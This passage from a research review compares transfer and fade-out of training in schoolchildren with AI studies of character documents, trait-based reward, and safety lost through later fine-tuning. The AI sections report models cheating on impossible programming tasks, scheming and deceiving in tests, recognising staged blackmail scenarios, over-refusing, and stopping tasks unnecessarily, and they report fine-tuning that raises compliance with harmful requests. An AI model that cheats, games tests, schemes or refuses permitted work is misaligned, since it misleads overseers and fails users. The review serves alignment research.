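The amount of text alone is an unlikely explanation, since the largest sets were about the same size and 14 million tokens of stories were enough to improve Anthropic's results noticeably. Tice's documents also give reasons, explaining why the AI rejected the other option, but they don't describe one consistent character or give a general account of the AI's values. OpenAI says it has yet to try documents about a model's spec.

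Later training may matter more. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. But if documents work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, as in the cheese experiment, this choice removed most of the examples through which they could have had an effect. Anthropic's general conversations included a small amount of safety data. Tice and colleagues' gains also persisted through later training that included safety examples.

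The kind of later training could also matter. Baines and colleagues gave another model documents about the charter and then taught it to assign crews. The documents raised its use of the charter by 34 percentage points when it learned from worked examples, but by only 8 when it learned the same task by reinforcement learning without writing out its reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks could have similarly weakened the effect in OpenAI's model, but Kutasov and colleagues' gains survived reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. Anthropic varied the conversations that followed its constitution documents, but then gave every version the same reinforcement learning. Neither company gave models the same documents and then compared reinforcement learning on reasoning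 tasks with reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

OpenAI also suggests that training a model on stories about AI safety makes the subject more prominent for the model and so helps it learn good behaviour later, whether the AIs in the stories behave well or badly. That would explain why stories about bad AIs sometimes helped. It might also explain part of Anthropic's gain, since Kutasov and colleagues report no comparison with documents about bad conduct that could rule it out. Both kinds of document might also make a model better at recognising tests. OpenAI did not check for this, and Anthropic's models could have recognised the blackmail scenario as staged even if their training documents never described it.

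To separate these explanations, a team could divide copies of one pretrained model into four groups and give each group either documents about a constitution, stories like Tice's, stories about bad AIs or no documents. The team would then train half of each group on reasoning tasks alone, and the other half on the same tasks plus examples of safe behaviour. If the constitution documents reduced misconduct only when safety examples followed, the missing safety training would explain much of OpenAI's result. If the constitution documents helped in both halves and stories like Tice's helped in neither, the content of the documents would be the better explanation. If stories about bad AIs worked as well as the constitution documents, developers would have to question whether the documents had taught the models anything about good character.

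## Experiments that train in one domain and test in another

A school might teach chess in the hope of improving maths results, and a developer might reward a model for honest medical answers in the hope that it will also stop cheating at programming. Researchers have tested for this kind of transfer by training people or models in one domain and testing them in another. Most attempts to produce it in people have failed, though two large trials found benefits in areas fairly different from what was taught. The main experiment on models, by OpenAI, found improvements on most of the tests it used.

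### Attempts to strengthen the mind in general

The paper *Cognitive Training* defines cognitive training as demanding mental activity meant to improve general cognitive ability. In working-memory training, for example, people might practise remembering longer and longer sequences of digits. If this strengthened memory itself, they should then reason better or learn more easily. People used to argue for teaching Latin on much the same grounds.

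*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined ten meta-analyses into one, a method called second-order meta-analysis. Four covered working-memory training in different groups, from children to older adults. The rest covered video games, music, chess and exergames, which mix mental and physical exercise. Near transfer here means better scores on memory tasks similar to the practised ones, and far transfer means better scores on tests of other abilities, such as reasoning, mental speed or language.

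Many of the original studies compared trained people with a group that did nothing, or nothing demanding. In such studies, trained people may do better partly because they expect to. A stronger study has an active control group, which spends the time on another engaging, mentally demanding activity.

Sala and colleagues also corrected for publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to stay unpublished. The typical study had only about 20 people in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect reliably. If mainly the successes appear in print, the smallest studies will show the largest effects. A regression can pick up this pattern:

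effect found in a study = b₀ + b₁ × standard error of the study

Standard errors shrink as studies get larger, so b₀ estimates the effect in a study of unlimited size. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Studies included | Near transfer, from working-memory training | Far transfer, from all the kinds of training |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
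| Only those with active control groups | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Only those with active control groups, corrected | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Near transfer shrank but remained, while far transfer disappeared. The average effect of music training was 0.19 across all studies but 0.03 in those with active controls, which shows how much the control group can matter. The ten averages for far transfer differed no more than chance would predict, so there was no sign that chess worked better than video games or memory exercises. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) likewise found almost no far transfer in 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial memory course.

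The zero in the last row is partly due to the method. When the regression gave no evidence of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally used whichever estimate was closest to zero, which may make the programmes look more alike than they are. Seven of the ten meta-analyses also came from Sala and collaborators, and only three chess studies had active controls. But the average with active controls was only 0.04 before any correction, so these choices don't change the answer much.

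Sala and colleagues call this lack of generalisation "an invariant of human cognition". That claim goes further than their data, which come from attempts to raise general ability, measured by cognitive and academic tests straight after the training. They did not study conduct. A lesson on handling quarrels teaches a pupil something specific to say or do in the next quarrel, so it can succeed without raising general ability. The results do undermine the case for teaching chess to raise maths scores.

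### Zambian girls who learned to negotiate

Many girls in Zambia leave school after ninth grade, when fees rise and parents have to decide whether to enrol them at a new school. *Negotiating a better future* (Ashraf, Bau and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a course in negotiation would improve girls' schooling. The researchers randomly assigned 2,366 eighth-grade girls at 29 schools in Lusaka to one of three groups (Ashraf and colleagues, 2019 draft).

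One group had six two-hour sessions over two weeks. The girls learned to work out what they really wanted, find out what the other person needed, and look for an agreement that gave both something. In one story from the course, two sisters quarrel over an orange and cut it in half. One eats the fruit from her half and throws away the peel, while the other uses only the peel from hers, for a cake. If they had asked each other why they wanted the orange, one could have had all the fruit and the other all the peel.

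The second group met as often as the first, with the same female mentors and free lunch, but played games, did homework or talked. This "safe space" group was an active control, used to measure the effect of attention and company without the lessons. The third group had no programme. The researchers also gave information about health and the benefits of education to some girls chosen at random from every group.

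By 11th grade, the negotiation course had raised enrolment by 5 percentage points, from about 42%, and enrolment in the more selective morning classes also by 5 points. The information had no effect. The course made little difference in ninth grade, when 91% of the girls without a programme stayed on anyway. These figures come from school records and from researchers who checked which girls were there, so unlike most SEL results they don't depend on ratings by teachers or pupils.

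The estimates for 10th and 11th grade range from 3 to 5 points, depending on which background differences the analysis adjusts for. The negotiation group's advantage over the safe space group is also less clear than its advantage over the group with no programme. It did significantly better than the safe space group at getting into morning classes, but its lead on overall enrolment could be chance. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the mentors or from time with other girls.

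Three to four months after the course, the researchers tested whether the girls would use the skill at home by asking them how they would deal with a sister who refuses to look after their brother when they need to study. Markers who didn't know which group each girl belonged to gave the negotiation group higher scores. Parents reported changes in behaviour too, but many probably knew which programme their daughter had attended.

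Better evidence came from a game in which each parent received tokens and could send some to the daughter. The researchers doubled whatever the parent sent, and the daughter decided how many to give back. Parent and daughter could talk first. Parents of girls who had taken the negotiation course sent more. In a 2017 draft, Ashraf and colleagues report that the training improved daughters' results when they could communicate with their parents, which suggests that what the daughters said made a difference. The game resembles paying school fees, since the parent pays first and has to trust the daughter to give something in return.

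On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, this is transfer over a moderate distance. The girls moved from a class with a friendly mentor to a home where children are expected to obey, and much more was at stake. But the subject hardly changed. The course was about reaching agreements, some activities copied situations the girls might face, and it taught them how to raise a request with an elder respectfully. Enrolment three years later is much closer to the lessons than it looks, because the parents and the school supplied the steps in between. One good conversation might persuade a father to pay a fee, and his daughter would then be enrolled even if she never negotiated again.

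### A reading course that raised maths scores

The Model of Reading Engagement (MORE) is an American course that teaches reading through science and social studies. It uses lessons, take-home books and an app to help young children connect new words and ideas. Researchers randomly assigned 30 schools in a large city district either to teach MORE from first grade or to continue their usual teaching. Because of the pandemic, every school then received the third-grade materials, so the trial compared pupils who had three years of the course with pupils who had one.

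Fourteen months after the course ended, the pupils with three years of it were ahead in maths by about 0.14 standard deviations. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, used data from 2,073 of the pupils to ask how a reading course could have done this. They split the effect into a part that ran through better reading and a remainder:

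effect through reading = effect of the course on reading × link between reading and maths

The course raised third-grade reading scores by 0.126 standard deviations. Among pupils with similar backgrounds and first-grade scores, each extra standard deviation in reading was associated with a fourth-grade maths score 0.56 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.07 standard deviations, about half of the course's total effect on fourth-grade maths.

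The maths test makes this plausible. In one sample question, a cafeteria manager orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday, which is 879 more than on Thursday, and the pupil has to find Thursday's order. A pupil who sees "more" and adds the numbers gets it wrong. Gilbert and Kim found no plain arithmetic questions in the published fourth-grade state tests.

Random assignment supports the estimate of the total effect on maths, but not the estimate of how much of it comes through reading. Reading skill itself wasn't randomly assigned, and a child who concentrates well may do better in both subjects. Gilbert and Kim calculate that an unmeasured trait would need a correlation of 0.34 with both reading and maths to make the link between them statistically insignificant. They consider that demanding, because the analysis already adjusts for earlier scores. But they also cite a meta-analysis in which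 executive function, the ability to plan and control one's attention, had a correlation of 0.37 with school performance. Traits like this would make the part of the effect that comes through reading look bigger than it is.

Gilbert and Kim ruled out two other explanations for the gain in maths scores. The course made pupils more engaged with reading, but greater engagement was not associated with better maths scores. The course had no significant effect on pupils' self-reported social and emotional skills, and those skills explained almost none of the gain. The training for the course could also have improved teachers' teaching in general. Gilbert and Kim think this unlikely because the training focused on the course's own lessons and few teachers reported using its methods elsewhere, but they had no observations of maths lessons to check.

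Whether this counts as far transfer depends on the definition, and Gilbert and Kim discuss three. If any gain in an untaught subject counts, the effect is 0.14. They prefer to define transfer as applying the taught skill to a new subject, which counts only the 0.07 that comes from better reading. A stricter critic could object that reading a word problem is still reading and count only the remaining effect of about 0.08, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero in this study.

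Thorndike and Woodworth would probably have agreed with the critic, since the lessons and the test share an obvious element, written English. Separate scores for word problems and plain sums would help settle this, but Gilbert and Kim did not have pupils' answers to individual questions. An earlier trial they cite supports the shared-element explanation. In that trial, teaching reading comprehension raised pupils' scores on maths word problems by about half a standard deviation, partly because pupils had learned how texts and word problems are structured.

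Scores on the broad state reading tests accounted for most of the indirect effect, and knowledge about the particular topics of the reading passages accounted for almost none. General reading ability is useful in nearly every school subject, so a course that improves it can help pupils in subjects the course didn't teach. Remembering sequences of digits has few such uses. The two successful trials taught skills that people use in many situations, and the pupils in the reading trial had years to practise theirs.

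### Rewarding a model for good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether good behaviour could spread between domains, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what might go wrong. They paired these with 12 domains, such as health, law, education and creative writing. They then used a language model to generate conversations from the pairs, instructing it to create hard cases where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a refusal would be enough.

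Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply. In one example from Jagadeesh and colleagues, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a study the model mentioned earlier. In a good reply, the model clearly withdraws the claim and offers only what the user can check. In another example, someone wants the status lights on a warehouse's robots to look brighter before important visitors arrive in 50 minutes, but changing them means updating the software on 620 machines, most of them in use. In a good reply, the model looks for a safer workaround, or updates a handful of idle robots with a plan for undoing the change.

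The team used these conversations for reinforcement learning, rewarding replies that showed the trait. The conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. To rule out extra training as the explanation for any difference, the team also trained a compute-matched baseline, which was the same starting model trained on the standard mixture alone with the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the kind used in training, the model trained with the conversations scored 0.607 on average, compared with 0.406 for the baseline.

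The more interesting results come from tests that the team had not built for this purpose. These covered deception, scheming, cheating, medical advice and more, with many task formats and scoring methods. The team also trained a version whose 5% was all health conversations and tested it outside health. On every test, a higher score means better behaviour.

| Training conversations | Outside tests | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change |
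|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 points |
| Health only | 19, none about health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 points |

One of the health-only model's largest gains was on programming tasks that have no honest solution, where a model can either admit that it can't solve the task or cheat. Its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though it still cheated often. On a test of general misalignment, its score rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27).

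The team also ran the experiment in reverse. They removed all health and science conversations from the 5%, trained another model on what remained, and tested it on ten sets of questions about health and mental health. It improved about as much as the model trained on every domain. Doctors wrote the marking criteria for some of these tests, so the improvement did not depend only on the standards of the people who designed the training.

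Medicine and programming are farther apart in subject than reading and word problems, but the tasks may still share elements. Telling a blogger that a study can't be verified is a little like telling a customer that a program can't be written, since both mean admitting an inconvenient fact. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the training and the tests may depend on a common tendency towards honesty. They see this as support for the hypothesis, because they set out to learn whether a few broad traits lie behind many kinds of good behaviour.

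### Other explanations for the model's gains

The training conversations were synthetic, and so are many safety tests, so a model might do better simply because it has become used to elaborate invented dilemmas. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions, much as cognitive training studies use an active control group. This control model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good traits improved on seven. Exposure to the conversations therefore can't explain the gains.

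The same check can't rule out that the model learned to please graders. Criteria written for truthfulness or careful planning reward visible caution and admissions of doubt, and graders in other tests may also favor these, even when the model's decision is no better. The variety of marking methods and the doctors' criteria make this less likely. In a stronger check, people who knew nothing about the training would compare the decisions in the two models' replies and ignore the tone.

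Sixteen of the 53 tests used real users' conversations, and the trained model did better on 14 of them, by an average of 3.6 points. Since the overall average gain was 9.1, the gain on the other 37 tests must have been about 11.5. The benefit therefore extends to real conversations, but it is about three times as large on the other tests. Part of that gap could come from the model recognising tests, or from ordinary conversations offering fewer chances to misbehave, which leaves less to improve.

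A general increase in caution explains some of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests across the safety tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, that average combines two kinds of test. Seven of the 20 tests measured the same traits used in training and showed an average gain of 0.20, while the 13 outside tests showed an average gain of 0.06. In a test of scheming and a test of deception in written reasoning, the advantage almost disappeared when refusals were excluded. Refusing to take part in a scheme is good behavior, but it demonstrates less than continuing the job honestly.

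The model also became more capable. Its score on a demanding test of software engineering rose from 0.234 to 0.305, and it did better on graduate-level science questions. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as evidence that the training did no harm. The gains could also mean that part of the improvement in conduct came from the model checking its work more thoroughly or understanding the questions better. That would still be transfer, but more of general carefulness than of fairness or honesty.

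Differences between training runs could also have contributed. The statistical tests reflect variation between questions, and the paper reports no repeated runs of the same training. If the baseline happened to be slightly worse than usual, many scores would shift together, and 44 wins out of 53 would look more convincing than they are. The striking result on impossible programming tasks also depends on the test used. In a separate set of such tasks, the model trained on all 12 domains misbehaved 47.3% of the time and the baseline 49.7%.

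Jagadeesh and colleagues leave open how training on the traits produces the wider change, whether a different list of traits would work as well, and whether other companies' models would respond similarly. Still, two of their results are hard to explain without some transfer. The reward made a difference even when the conversations stayed the same, and gains from training on health carried over to other subjects, as did gains from other subjects to health.

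### How the effects in people and models compare

In people, the average far transfer from cognitive training is close to zero, and the reading course raised maths scores by 0.14 standard deviations. The 5-percentage-point gain in Zambia is about 0.10 standard deviations. This uses √(p × (1 − p)) as a rough standard deviation for a yes-or-no outcome such as enrolment, where p is the share of people with the outcome. Here p is 0.42, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49. These effects are small by most standards, though two extra years of school are a large benefit to a girl who gets them.

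The experiment can't give an effect size comparable to the Zambian one, because it has only one trained model and one baseline. If the model's programming score were the share of honest attempts, a rise from 0.136 to 0.400 would be 0.77 standard deviations, more than seven times the effect in Zambia. But that standard deviation would describe the variation between one model's attempts, not between learners. A comparable figure would require many separately trained models. Even then, the models would probably differ from each other far less than children do, so a modest change in behaviour could produce a very large effect size.

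The training is also hard to compare. The negotiation course lasted 12 hours, and the girls' parents, friends and teachers went on influencing them afterwards. Conversations about good conduct were 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, but the developer controlled the other 95% too and tested the model as soon as the training ended. A developer can reward thousands of replies one by one, which no teacher could do for a pupil.

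The reliability of these results is easier to compare than the size of the effects. The finding that cognitive training doesn't spread rests on more than 200 groups of participants and dozens of research teams. The Zambian and American results come from one large randomised trial each, and the result for AI models comes from a single experiment by OpenAI. Early studies of brain training also reported wide benefits, which shrank when other researchers added active control groups and larger samples. OpenAI's experiment has a good control, but nobody can yet estimate how many similar experiments failed and went unpublished. The most useful next step would be for another laboratory to train several copies of a different model on health conversations alone and test whether they also cheat less at programming.

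## Follow-up studies of pupils and of models trained further

Lessons in self-control matter most years later, when former pupils are finishing school, looking for work or deciding whether to hit someone. Few trials follow pupils for that long. For a language model, the closest equivalent to those later years is further training. A developer or customer may train it again, perhaps to improve its Korean or to answer customers' emails, and unintentionally change other behaviour.

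### Becoming a Man in Chicago

In the first activity of Becoming a Man, a programme for teenage boys in Chicago, the boys pair up and one boy in each pair gets a ball. The other has 30 seconds to take it from him. Almost all try to force open their partner's fist. The counsellor then points out that nobody asked for the ball, and the boys who were holding one usually say they would have handed it over if asked.

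Youth Guidance, a local non-profit, developed the programme. Groups of about eight boys meet for an hour a week during the school day. Counsellors mostly avoid telling them the right thing to do, because in some neighbourhoods a boy who never fights back becomes an easy victim. But reacting the same way to a teacher who tells him to stop talking gets him into trouble. The programme teaches boys to notice an automatic reaction and check whether it suits the situation. Much of this is practice in recognising what kind of situation they are in, the step at which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed.

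Heller, Shah and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?*, reported two randomised trials.

| | 2009–10 trial | 2013–15 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Boys in the trial | 2,740 | 2,064 |
| Sessions offered | 27 in one year | Up to 45 over two years |
| Attended at least once, of those offered a place | 49% | 52% |
| Effect on participants' arrests | 28% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Effect on participants' arrests for violent crime | 45% fewer | 50% fewer |

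These are estimated effects on boys who took part, and about half of those offered a place never came. The calculation is:

effect on participants = difference between the two groups ÷ share of the offered group who took part

Because 49% of those given the offer attended, the effect on participants is about twice the difference between the whole groups. This calculation is valid only if the offer had no effect on those who didn't attend.

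The arrest data come from police records and include conduct far from the classroom. Arrests for disorderly conduct and disobeying an officer didn't change in either trial. These should show the clearest drop if boys were arrested less just because they had learned to talk to the police more politely.

In the 2009–10 trial, the only one of the two with later data, the effect on arrests didn't outlast the programme, but the effect on schooling did. During the programme, participants scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of attendance, grades and staying enrolled, and the following year they scored 0.19 higher. On-time graduation later rose by 7 percentage points, from 38%, though this result was only marginally significant. Estimates for graduating at any time ranged from 6 to 9 points, depending on how the researchers counted boys who had left the district.

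One possible reason for the difference is that course credits accumulate. A boy who passes his courses this year starts the next one closer to a diploma, even if he has gone back to his old habits. Staying out of fights this year gives him no such head start on avoiding them the next.

To find out what the boys had learned, Heller and colleagues had 490 boys from the 2013–15 trial play a game for real money. Each boy received ten one-dollar bills, and then a "partner", who was actually a member of the research team, took six of them. The boy then decided how much to take from the partner in return. Boys who were offered the programme spent 80% longer on the decision than those who weren't, but retaliated about as much.

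That fits the idea that the programme taught boys to slow down, and counts against the idea that it made them kinder in general. It is less clear how thinking longer would prevent a fight if the boys then made much the same choice. Yeager's course on whether people can change did reduce retaliation in a similar game. In the study of the boys' programme, only 490 of the 1,551 eligible boys agreed to play, and they may have differed from the rest.

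A third trial offers better evidence that such lessons can last. In some of its units, Chicago's juvenile detention centre introduced daily group sessions much like Becoming a Man, rewards for good behaviour and stricter educational requirements for staff. Chance influenced which units boys entered. Among 2,693 admissions, time in a reformed unit reduced returns to the centre by 13 percentage points within two months of release and by 16 points within 18 months, when the boys no longer had the staff or the rewards. But the centre introduced the reforms together, so the trial can't show how much the group sessions contributed.

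### What happened when the programme grew

After the first results, Becoming a Man attracted more than $100 million in new public money and spread to cities including Boston, Los Angeles and London, according to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man*. The Crime Lab, which had run the earlier trials, also tested the programme in two more groups of Chicago schools as part of an experiment with maths tutoring, and found no statistically significant effect in either group.

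The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) combines all four school trials, with 9,804 pupils. Two trials seemed to show benefits, one was mixed and one seemed to show harm. Together they suggest that taking part reduced arrests for violent crime by 19% to 37%, depending on when the researchers measured the effect, and improved school engagement by 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations. Only the higher figure in each range is statistically significant. The Crime Lab's public summary gives the reduction in arrests only as "up to 37%", which makes the result look firmer than it is.

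Too few sessions can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the 2009–10 trial attended 11 sessions on average. Those in the later trial, which also assigned some boys to tutoring, attended almost 29 and did no better. This counts against the idea that a skill lasts if the training is long enough, though the two trials took place in different schools and years.

In the largest expansion, only 31% of the boys offered a place ever came. Dividing by 0.31 instead of 0.5 magnifies chance differences as well as real ones, so a useful programme would be harder to detect. But low attendance wouldn't make a helpful programme look harmful, except by chance. The University of Chicago Crime Lab also considered differences in the pupils, in the other help their schools offered and in how well counsellors delivered the sessions, but its data didn't support the most obvious explanations. Luck may also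 have inflated the earlier results, since a programme is most likely to expand after an unusually good result.

Schools that adopt Becoming a Man today therefore have good reason to think the programme can change how pupils behave outside the classroom, but much less reason to expect it to have that effect on their own pupils.

### Montreal and Zurich, decades later

In the 1980s, researchers in Montreal identified about 250 disruptive boys in kindergartens in poor neighbourhoods. They gave a randomly chosen group of them two years of training, starting at about age seven. The boys practised social skills and self-control at school in small groups that included well-behaved classmates. Their parents received training at home in skills such as setting rules and responding to bad behaviour.

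Yann Algan and colleagues reported in 2022 on the boys' lives up to age 39. As adolescents, the trained boys had more self-control and trusted people more than the untrained boys did. As young adults, they had more education and committed fewer crimes. Tax and benefit records showed that they later earned about 20% more a year from work and received almost 40% less in social transfers.

With so few boys, the true difference in earnings could be much smaller or larger than 20%. The programme met several of the conditions that the theories of learning suggest. The boys practised with real classmates, and their parents learned to encourage the same behaviour at home, so the training was closer to the boys' everyday lives. The trial cannot show whether the boys would have done as well without their parents' training.

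Researchers in Zurich tested PATHS, the long course of emotional and social lessons described earlier, in an experiment with 56 primary schools. Giuseppe Sorrenti and colleagues followed the children for more than a decade. Those who had taken the lessons were more likely to complete an academic high school and enrol at university.

The children also became less impulsive and disruptive, and their school marks improved, but they scored no higher on standardised tests, so they had probably not learned more of the subjects tested. Teachers may have given calmer pupils higher marks because their work was steadier, or simply because the teachers liked them more. Marks help decide who goes on to academic schools in Zurich, so even a temporary improvement in behaviour at the right age could lead to a university place years later.

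These long follow-ups are impressive, but they don't show whether the pupils kept the skill they were taught. A man's earnings at 39 can reflect self-control he still has, or a diploma he earned because he had more self-control at 15. Separating the two would take a test of the skill in adulthood, such as the game with the dollar bills.

### Why gains fade, and which might last

Fade-out is the shrinking of a programme's effect after the programme ends. It can happen even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose taught pupils score 60 on a test of handling conflict and untaught pupils score 50. Three years later, both groups score about 70. The taught pupils have kept everything they learned and continued to improve, but the untaught pupils have caught up.

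Drew Bailey and colleagues proposed in 2017 that lessons have lasting effects when they teach skills that teaching can change, that are fundamental to later learning or success, and that pupils are unlikely to acquire otherwise. Gilbert and Kim cite this proposal in their study of the reading course.

Many lessons teach skills that most children would learn anyway, such as taking turns, so a universal programme spends much of its time on pupils who don't need it. The Montreal researchers chose boys who were already disruptive and less likely to grow out of it without help. That may be part of why their results lasted, though no trial has compared the same training in disruptive and ordinary boys over thirty years.

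The other conditions can also be hard to meet. General intelligence is fundamental, but results from brain training suggest that short courses can hardly change it. A particular phrase for refusing a cigarette is easy to teach, but little else depends on it. Gilbert and Kim think the reading course's way of organising new knowledge may have all three properties.

Bailey and colleagues described two other ways for an effect to last. Sometimes a programme helps a child past a critical point, such as an admissions decision, and the benefit continues after the skill has faded. The Zurich results could be an example. Sometimes later conditions sustain the skill, as when a child who learned to read early moves into a class that builds on it.

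That second possibility may explain why arrests in Chicago returned to their usual level. Young men tend to commit fewer crimes as they grow older, but the effect probably vanished too soon for the comparison boys to have caught up that way. The boys in the programme no longer had the weekly group or its counsellor, and they faced the same streets and rivalries as before. If this is right, continuing a programme in a lighter form might work better than packing more into its first year, though the trials didn't test this.

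### Training for safety, then for helpfulness

Researchers can control a model's later training, but not what happens to a pupil after a course. The Anthropic team found that gains from document training survived later reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's team has examined whether good traits resist harmful fine-tuning. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) examined what happens to careful behaviour when later training rewards only completing the task.

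The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model works with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user whose disk is almost full asks the model to free as much space as possible, without mentioning that some files are important. In another, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without specifying the dose. A second model simulates what each tool returns, and a third scores the completed task from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.

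Plaut expected further training to make safe models less safe, as it usually does, but these models had little safety to lose. All 19 openly available models tested did poorly, although the four chosen for further training had already received safety training from their developers. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. In the dosage task, one of them guessed a new dose and entered it. This is one more sign that safety training for conversations may not carry over to work with tools.

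Plaut first trained the four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters each, to be safe on these tasks. The training used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of responses to the same task and makes the better-scoring one more likely relative to the other. Plaut then trained the safer models in the same way on pairs chosen for helpfulness alone. Half of the 144 tasks were used for training and the other half for testing. The model that judged the final results was always different from the one whose scores had guided the training, so the trained models couldn't succeed just by producing what one judge scored highly.

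The main result depends on this measure:

share of safety kept = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Plaut found that models kept an average of 84% of their safety gain after further training for helpfulness. The gain is measured against helpfulness training alone. For example, if a model scored 2.5 for safety after safety training, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.3 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, it would have kept 0.8 of a possible 1.0, or 80%. The average was the same at both training strengths that Plaut tried, and individual models ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%.

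In the reverse order, models trained for helpfulness and then for safety kept only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain on average. This asymmetry could mean that caution is unusually durable, or that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo anything. Plaut doubts the second explanation but hasn't ruled it out. It is a reasonable concern, because the safety-trained models had lost a good deal of helpfulness and the later helpfulness training recovered only a little of it.

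Across all the training schedules, safety gains came with a steady loss of helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training for both at once gave a result near the same line, although it had far fewer examples. The trade-off is not inherent in the tasks, since OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose transcripts were among the training examples, averaged about 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness.

One published transcript suggests that the smaller models learned a habit of stopping to ask rather than an understanding of when to stop. After safety training, the model that had guessed the dose asked the user for it, which was right. But it ended the job at the same time as it tried to look up the patient's details, so the lookup never ran. It scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. A habit of stopping to ask scores well for safety on many of these tasks and may be easier to keep than an understanding of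 when to stop.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

In conversations, where safety usually means refusing dangerous requests, later training often weakens it more. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 ordinary questions and answers with the help of a language model, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time and then gave them 440 harmful requests. Some results for English requests appear below.

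| Model | Complied before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 30% | 66% | 72% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 35% | 38% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 83% | 70% | 73% | 37% |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless data made one model comply with far more harmful requests and another, Qwen, with fewer. Qwen may not have become safer, since it also became less likely to answer harmless questions and may just have been getting worse at everything. The larger models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, generally changed less. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma behaved almost as before when fine-tuned and tested in English, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Hawkins and colleagues used fairly aggressive training settings, but the smaller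 version of Gemma also complied with more harmful requests after training with gentler settings.

Safety tests after further training also need to cover languages that the training didn't use. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge flagged 5.2% of its Korean answers to harmful requests before the training and 17.9% afterwards, with no detectable change in English. The Korean figure rose just as much when the team left out the Korean examples. Random changes of the same size to the model's parameters had no such effect, so something about the training itself caused the rise.

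Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that further training harms safety most when its examples resemble the earlier safety examples. They started from two Llama 2 models without safety training so they could choose the safety data themselves. For each later task, they picked either the most similar or the least similar safety examples, measuring similarity by the angle between the models' internal activations, much as Li and colleagues did for harmful training.

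After training on 5,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to about 7% of test requests, whichever set of examples it had learned from. After it then learned to summarise everyday chats, the rate rose to 39% if the safety examples had resembled the chats and 36% if they hadn't. The effect of similarity was small compared with the increase in both cases.

The 13-billion-parameter model showed a wider gap after the same task, with 80% for the versions trained on similar examples and 70% for the others. Part of this gap existed before the later training, when the averages were 17% and 10%. Hsiung and colleagues propose that similar data overwrite the safety training by changing the same parts of the network that hold it. Psychologists have found a comparable effect in human memory, where learning one list of words makes it harder to recall a similar list learned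 earlier. Similarity helps a learner apply a skill, but it may also let later learning interfere with that skill.

### Broken answers that count as dangerous ones

Some of this erosion may be measurement error. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions that require a single-letter answer. Some of the models then used this format even when asked for help with something dangerous, and replied with a letter.

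Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, marked many single-letter replies such as "C" as unsafe, though they can't help anyone commit a crime. It rated 49% of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses as harmful after the science training, up from 27%. The team recommends checking how coherent a model's answers are before interpreting its safety score.

Results also depend on the choice of test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after training on school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than before on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. They also found that safety often fell during the first two passes through the training data and recovered later, so researchers who stopped training early could report damage that further training would have repaired.

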